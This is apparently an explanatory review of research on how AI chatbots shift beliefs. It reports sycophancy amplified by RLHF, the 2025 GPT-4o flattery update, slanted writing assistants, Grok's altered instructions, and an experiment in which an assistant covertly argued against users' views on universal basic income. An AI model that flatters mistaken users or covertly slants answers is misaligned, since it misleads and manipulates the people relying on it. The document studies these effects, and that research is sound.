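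Appeals to values don't seem necessary for correcting factual beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One chatbot tailored its case to the person's information and another to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims, with no significant difference between them.

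Correcting a fact can still change an attitude that rests on it. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced that belief, and people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. But in the experiment after Charlie Kirk's death, the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already so low that it had little room to fall.

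Telling a chatbot to be accurate protects users less on questions of value, because both sides usually have true facts to cite. On voter ID, for example, one chatbot could tell voters only about proven cases of fraud, and another only about eligible people without identification. Both could pass a fact-check of every sentence and still move their users in opposite directions.

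## What happens when a chatbot agrees with its user or leans one way

In the experiments on persuasion, researchers told a chatbot what to argue for. Chatbots can also influence people without such instructions. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever its user already thinks, while a slanted one favors the same side with every user.

### How a taste for approval becomes a habit of agreeing

People tend to like agreement, which can affect the ratings used in post-training. Suppose a user plans to quit their job to sell candles and asks a chatbot what it thinks. One reply praises their courage and suggests names for the shop. Another points out that the plan leaves out rent. If slightly more than half of raters choose the first reply, and raters make similar choices across thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to score agreement a little higher.

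Training the chatbot to earn higher scores can then turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training, in which the chance of each reply changes according to the formula

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reply's score, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and replies that agree score 0.2 points higher than replies that don't. A gap of 0.2 means raters prefer the agreeing reply only 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so the chatbot agrees with mistaken users 76% of the time. Real reward models are imperfect and training stops short of this ideal, so the actual change may be larger or smaller.

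In real preference data, raters favour agreement only modestly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) scored pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's datasets on 23 features and tested which ones predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was right. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Raters don't simply reward flattery, but the formula shows why even a small bias in their choices can matter.

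### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, but it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

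The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The company's own account includes no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

Before its release, the update looked good on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Measuring whether users like a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether it is too eager to please, because that eagerness makes users like it more.

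Engagement-ranked feeds have a similar weakness. Companies tune both feeds and chatbots on users' immediate responses because they can't easily measure whether people end up better informed. But a reply can count as engagement whether the user is delighted or furious, so a feed may increase engagement by showing people posts they hate, whereas a chatbot trained on approval is rewarded for pleasing them.

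The remedies for feeds and chatbots therefore differ too. In the study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter feeds were less angry when they were based on what people said they wanted to see. But what people say they like is part of the reason chatbots agree with their users.

### How much current models agree with their users

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model, and consider letting volunteers try new versions early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and the instructions that ChatGPT receives.

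Chatbots still take their users' side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There has been no significant trend since 2024, so there is little sign that developers have fixed the problem or that competition is making it worse. The questions were mostly about money and forecasts, and models might behave differently with someone who is angry or distressed.

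Instructions make a large difference to how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to agree even at the expense of accuracy. In one test, the user stated an opinion before asking a question. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

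| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

So a developer could make this model much less sycophantic without retraining it. Developers may choose not to partly because people value warmth. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbots in them. The chatbots they found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic to them.

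Measured rates of sycophancy depend on what researchers count. One study of answers about mathematics and medicine found a rate of 58%, but Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this figure includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected itself.

### What agreement does to political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate each person's view and another to question it, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

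According to Iyer's summary, talking with the validating chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small compared with the main persuasion study, where the average chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the validating chatbot's effect is weaker evidence about the chatbots people normally use.

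The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the person's view, and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that one-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversations. A chatbot that gives one-sided facts could therefore make its users more extreme even without validating them.

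People preferred the validating chatbots and chose to use them more. They also thought these chatbots were unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, although the researchers had told both to take a side. Talking with the validating chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Advice about quarrels

People increasingly ask chatbots for advice on personal problems, where there may be no fact to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer behaved badly. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, on average. Because of this selection, the figure doesn't measure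 how often chatbots and people disagree about conflicts in general.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table gives the differences, on seven-point scales, between people whose chatbot took their side and those whose chatbot didn't.

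| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral wording | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. But even a half-point difference could decide whether someone apologises. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a reply that didn't take the participant's side, compared with 50% after one that did. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

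People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when the same reply was labelled as human, but it had about the same effect on their judgement either way.

The main weakness is that the live chat had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot. According to the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap of 1.03 points could therefore come partly from the disapproving chatbot talking people out of a reasonable view of the quarrel. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conflicts, so less willingness to apologise was not necessarily a mistake.

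### Whether ordinary sycophancy pushes people further

To learn what everyday sycophancy does, researchers need to compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating a government policy. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot or a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

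The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the person's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, when they should have moved further apart if they had taken its arguments at face value. Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

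The most likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. If 62% of the arguments support a person's leaning, the other 38% oppose it, and some of those may be new to the person. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 SD, on questions with a correct answer. When the more sycophantic chatbot raised the supporting share to 77%, however, the narrowing almost disappeared (0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero).

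Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident in a guess without bringing them closer to the right answer. They used a version of a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a set of numbers. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers going up by two" when the rule is "any rising numbers". A helpful chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 gives a true example of the rule but only confirms the guess, whereas 3, 7, 20 would show that it is too narrow. People using a standard GPT model became more confident by 5.4 points over three rounds (d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation).

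The two results are compatible. In the number puzzle, people need examples that don't fit their guess, and a chatbot that builds on the guess may never supply any. In most of the economic decisions, the chatbot raised at least some opposing points. The economic decisions also differ from quarrels and political convictions because few people have much pride at stake in a sales forecast.

Theoretical models also reach different conclusions. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false certainty, because each round of validation leads to a bolder claim, which the chatbot also validates. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who know how much a chatbot flatters can discount the flattery, as a manager might with an employee who praises every idea. Which model applies depends on how accurately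 people judge how much a chatbot flatters them, and the participants who thought validating chatbots were unbiased evidently misjudged it.

### Whether people want more of it

Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found a clear preference for chatbots that agree with their users. Cheng and colleagues' live-chat participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But both studies compared the agreeable chatbot with one that opposed the user. Few people would enjoy being told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable, so these results don't show that people want more flattery than they already get.

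Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with a chatbot and another 198 get feedback from one on their emails. People rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but they did not rate the extra-sycophantic ones any higher. The type of chatbot did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or the quality of their final emails.

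Companies therefore seem to have little to gain by making chatbots more sycophantic, but they may lose some approval by making them less so. The current level may already be close to what users like best, which would also explain why it has barely changed since 2024.

### Asking for the answer one already has

A chatbot that doesn't flatter its users can still give them one-sided answers if they ask one-sided questions. A person who asks "Why is nuclear power dangerous?" will get a list of dangers, all of which may be true. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran two experiments on whether conversational search encourages such questions. People asked more questions that favoured their existing view when they used LLM-based search than when they used ordinary web search.

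In the second experiment, the LLM expressed an opinion. Users' questions became even more one-sided when that opinion matched their own, and an opposing opinion did little to reduce the bias, as Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) note in reviewing the research in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. One possible reason is that a chatbot answers the question and invites a follow-up on the same lines, while a page of search results shows headlines the user did not ask for. These experiments used early systems, and newer chatbots may be more likely to mention the other side without prompting.

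### Writing assistants that lean one way

A slanted system pushes every user towards the same side, whatever they already think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, set up to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those without to write a paragraph agreeing with its side, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

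Two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found that attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, similar to the effect of a chatbot that openly argues its case.

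People who did not accept the suggested text also shifted their views, so the effect cannot come only from people presenting the assistant's words as their own. Just reading a suggestion may bring an argument to mind while a person is working out what to say.

Most participants noticed neither the slant nor the change in their own views. The researchers warned some of them about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that this was surprising because warnings and debriefings had worked against misinformation in earlier research. People can reject a claim once they know it is false, but when they know that suggestions are slanted, they still have to work out what they would have thought without them.

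These experiments show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted ordinary assistants are. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so the results can't show whether the change lasts.

### Slanted answers and the Grok episode

*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a 2026 experiment, tested slant and sycophancy together. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system and whether the tool's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Participants were probably easier to influence on this topic than they would be on abortion or gun control, because many people know little about ranked-choice voting.

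This fits two of the sycophancy results. Rathje and colleagues traced the change in opinions mainly to one-sided facts, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot's choice of arguments predicted people's decisions better than its flattery did. Flattery probably affects beliefs less than any other part of sycophancy, though it is the easiest part to notice.

The best-known case of slant in a public chatbot came in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and researchers have rejected. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions for the version of Grok that replies on X, telling it to give a particular response on a political subject. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review before anyone could change them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

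Users noticed Grok's remarks because they had nothing to do with the questions asked. The writing assistants went unnoticed partly because their suggestions were on the subject people were already writing about. Nobody measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's beliefs, and such obviously irrelevant ones may well have made readers more suspicious. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version of this in their eight-week field experiment.

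Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps outsiders catch a change like the one in May 2025, provided the published version is the one in use. It would not reveal a slant that came from training. To find that, outsiders have to ask the chatbot the same questions many times and compare its answers with those of other chatbots.

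## Whether AI persuasion carries over into ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments on persuasion, people talked about politics with a chatbot because researchers paid them to. Outside an experiment, they can ignore the chatbot or ask it about something else. Two groups of researchers have tested how much difference this makes. One advertised a political chatbot and counted the replies. The other gave thousands of people a general-purpose assistant that, without warning, argued with them about one policy for eight weeks.

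### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then has to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to chatbots. In its simplest form,

share of people persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who change their minds

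Laboratory experiments measure how much a message persuades people who receive it, but not how many people would receive it in ordinary life, because every participant is shown the message. To estimate that number, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. One advertisement offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two.

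The researchers compared the cost of winning a vote this way with the cost of an unskippable YouTube ad. In their survey experiments, a conversation and a video each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
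| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, users of the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the assumptions in the third column. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would persuade people as well in real life as in the survey, whereas a video would keep only 1% of its effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would remain, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of the YouTube advertisement to about $7 per persuaded voter.

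Even with the 1% assumption, the two methods are about equally effective per person who sees the advertisement. The video persuades 0.05% of its viewers, while the chatbot persuades 5% of the 0.9% who write at least two messages, or about 0.044% overall. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield an estimated 57,000 votes.

These experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were about as persuasive as the videos. In the later comparison of leading models, Chen and colleagues found chatbots more persuasive than a campaign-style video. This greater persuasiveness raises the second factor in the formula but does not change the first.

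The eight-week experiment tested whether a company with a popular chatbot could change users' political views during conversations about everyday tasks, such as planning holidays or fixing spreadsheets. Unlike a political campaign, such a company doesn't have to pay to reach an audience, but its users come for help with things other than politics.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built an assistant with most features of the commercial ones, including web search, file uploads and a voice mode. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, to get used to it. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over their preferences.

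The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Another 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

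The hidden instruction told the assistant to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, when subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation came up and the addition fitted naturally. Otherwise, the assistant was not to bring up UBI. For example, a user who asked how to budget after losing a job might get practical advice, followed by a remark that some people see UBI as a cushion in that situation.

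Choosing UBI as the topic made persuasion easier for the assistant, because few Americans have firm views about it and it comes up naturally in many everyday conversations. An AI company might also want to promote UBI, because some people in the industry see it as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

The table compares the effects of the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first row is an index of three questions about UBI, and the second is the question in that index about a payment of $1,500 a month.

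| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was only just significant, on a one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no effect and no sign of one building up.

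### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The researchers had expected that nearly everyone whose assistant had the hidden instruction would encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on its home page. Every group got these additions, so the comparison between groups remained fair. By the end, 60% had encountered the topic, and the assistant had mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations.

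In some of those conversations it hedged or failed to argue its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant did argue that side by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on the people reached, the researchers divided the average effect by this share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This assumes the instruction changed views only among people who had such a conversation. If the hedged mentions also shifted views a little, the true figure is lower still.

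Low exposure accounts for only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The message reached 51% of people. If each of them had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is five times what the researchers found. The remaining factor of five comes from the message's weaker effect on the people it reached.

Weak models are unlikely to be the cause. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single open conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

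A better explanation is that the assistant said little about UBI. In a typical conversation with hidden persuasion, sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Chatbots in the laboratory seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and two sentences at the end of an answer about mortgages can't supply much. The reader is also thinking about the mortgage and has no reason to raise doubts about UBI that the assistant could answer.

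The difference between supporters and opponents of UBI is further evidence that delivery was the problem. In the open conversations, supporters moved more than opponents did (0.42 SD against 0.22), so they were not especially stubborn. But under hidden persuasion they moved less (0.022 against 0.057). The assistant had more difficulty working in arguments against UBI, and often granted the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the two effects under hidden persuasion could be due to chance.

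Timing also matters, because people answered questions about UBI immediately after the open conversation, whereas the final survey might have come weeks after the last hidden mention. Among participants who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those who had one in the seven days before the survey, it was 0.09 SD. These estimates are less reliable than the main result because people's own use of the assistant determined who had a recent opening.

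The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too. If about 40% of it remained after a month, as in the large British study of 2025, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.14, only twice the hidden effect per person reached. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have tested this, but they dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

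It is less clear whether more mentions would have helped. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The average effect was already close to zero, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

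### A hidden slant on the user's own subject

The assistant did better in a side experiment in July, before the main one began. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. With half of them, the assistant followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. With the others, it presented both sides.

The slanted version moved people's attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The slanted version also changed a factual belief by making people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health.

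These figures are not strictly comparable with those for UBI, since the topic, questions and control groups differed. But they suggest that an assistant can persuade people without announcing that it is trying to. When the user has come to discuss the subject, the assistant can slant the whole answer by choosing which studies to mention or omit. With UBI, it had to fit its case into asides in a conversation about something else.

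The side experiment is therefore closer to what would happen if a company slanted its chatbot's answers to political questions. It also resembles the experiments in which slanted search tools and writing assistants changed people's views. The influence a company could have this way depends on how often people ask such questions.

### How often people bring up politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes academic research and dealing with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked whom or what to vote for.

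*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. This is much lower than the 5.75% figure because it covers a narrower category. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In the eight states that held primaries in May and had enough data to compare, the political share of conversations rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later.

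The participants in the UBI experiment behaved similarly. A keyword search classified 0.74% of their 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks as about the midterms. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3%, and abortion in 0.04%. A company that wanted to change minds about abortion would have had far fewer opportunities than the researchers had for UBI.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever discuss an election with a chatbot is bound to be higher. At 0.51%, someone with ten conversations a week would have one about an election roughly every 20 weeks, though in practice some people will have many and others none. Velez and colleagues suspect that most people who raise politics already follow it closely, and such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

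A September average also misses the rise in election questions around Election Day. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Because the effects of persuasion fade within weeks, a slant in AI answers would help a candidate most when questions about voting peak.

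Most people who asked about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But people who asked about contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to want help deciding. Voters also have the least other information about these contests to weigh against a chatbot's answer. A slanted answer about a county judge could therefore have more effect than one about a president, though nobody seems to have tested this.

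Some voters do get a definite recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and described the races, then advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member. The voter had told Claude which outcome to avoid and asked for strategic advice, so Claude was helping with a goal the voter already had, but its advice could still have changed the vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also reports on voters who use AI to research their ballots or choose a candidate.

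All the percentages from ordinary use come from Claude, and ChatGPT's users may ask about different things.

### Campaigns that use AI to write for others

Political operatives can also use a chatbot to write posts and articles for people who never talk to it. Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations in its September sample, or roughly five in 250,000, broke its rules on election integrity. This figure covers only the attempted misuse that the company's methods recognised on one service.

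The number of requests made to an AI is weak evidence of how many people its output reaches, because one request might produce an article that thousands of people read while another produces a hundred posts that nobody sees. Operators still have to get people's attention, and cheaper writing does not guarantee that. Chen and colleagues studied only conversations, and they acknowledge that flooding social media with AI-written material might be more cost-effective.

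### What users noticed

Hidden persuasion can also lose a company some goodwill. At the end of the eight weeks, people whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it 0.12 SD more biased than the control group rated theirs, and 0.13 SD higher on how hard it tried to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. These differences were all between 0.12 and 0.15 points on the survey's five-point scales.

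The bias was much easier to notice in the open conversation. People rated that chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that had talked with them about autumn. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might therefore persuade more users, but many more would notice.

It is unclear whether users would leave. The hidden instruction did not detectably reduce trust in the assistant or the number of messages people sent, but the researchers were paying them to keep using it. The differences in ratings were only just significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Participants also knew from sign-up that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

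### How far the result extends

A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, who only gave the models a deliberately restrained instruction. It could train its chatbot for persuasion, which made chatbots more effective in the 2025 study and might also teach one to make better use of a brief chance to persuade. It could also steer the chatbot toward biased sources. Its users might have relied on the chatbot for years, compared with about three months in the experiment. Participants who trusted the assistant at the start did move somewhat more than the others (0.060 SD against 0.021), but this difference could be due to chance.

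Other aspects of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, added features that created openings to discuss UBI, and chose a subject on which few people had made up their minds. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

The experiment also covered only one issue. A company might give its chatbot a general lean to the left or right, which would affect many more conversations than a lean on a single policy. That would partly make up for the rarity, but it would also give outsiders many more answers in which to detect the lean.

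An average effect this small could still decide a close election. Suppose that a fifth of voters use the same chatbot and that it persuades one in a hundred of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Those switches, by 0.2% of all voters, would change the margin by 0.4 percentage points, because each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. One in a hundred is the experiment's estimate for the $1,500 payment, but the true effect could easily be zero, and a choice between candidates is probably harder to change than an opinion about UBI. The change in the margin would be proportional to the number of users, so the same slant would have twice the effect if two-fifths of voters used the chatbot.

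## How often people accept wrong answers from machines

Most people who ask a chatbot when a shop closes or what a symptom means want an answer they can use, and have no opinion for it to change. The risk is that they will use a wrong answer. Researchers were measuring how often people did this with other machines, such as automated aids in aircraft cockpits, decades before ChatGPT appeared.

### Errors of commission and omission

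Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues divided the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking other sources or despite contrary information from them, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when a driver misses a speed camera that the app didn't announce.

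*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study in which pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights where they could make both errors. Across their research, the team found both errors in professional pilots and students, whether they worked alone or in two-person crews.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

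| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than people without it where it worked, and about 6 fewer where it failed. They did better overall, but made mistakes that people without the aid hardly ever made. They followed most of its wrong instructions even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain their mistakes. Nothing serious depended on the buttons, so the students may have been less careful than a pilot with passengers.

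In the leading explanation, people with several tasks give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued this in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A student who is busy with the joystick looks at the gauges less often if the aid usually announces a problem, which saves effort until the aid fails. The same process can produce errors of commission, either because people don't look at the other instruments or look without taking in what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

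Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias, since researchers have also found it in people with only one task. Some answers are hard to verify no matter how closely a person checks them.

In a 2012 review of the evidence from medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues recommended counting the cases in which a clinician's correct judgement becomes wrong after bad advice from a machine. This happened in 6 to 11% of cases in the studies they reviewed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a pooled analysis which found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. If clinicians working alone made 20 wrong decisions in 100, they would make about 25 with wrong advice.

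*Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart recordings in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

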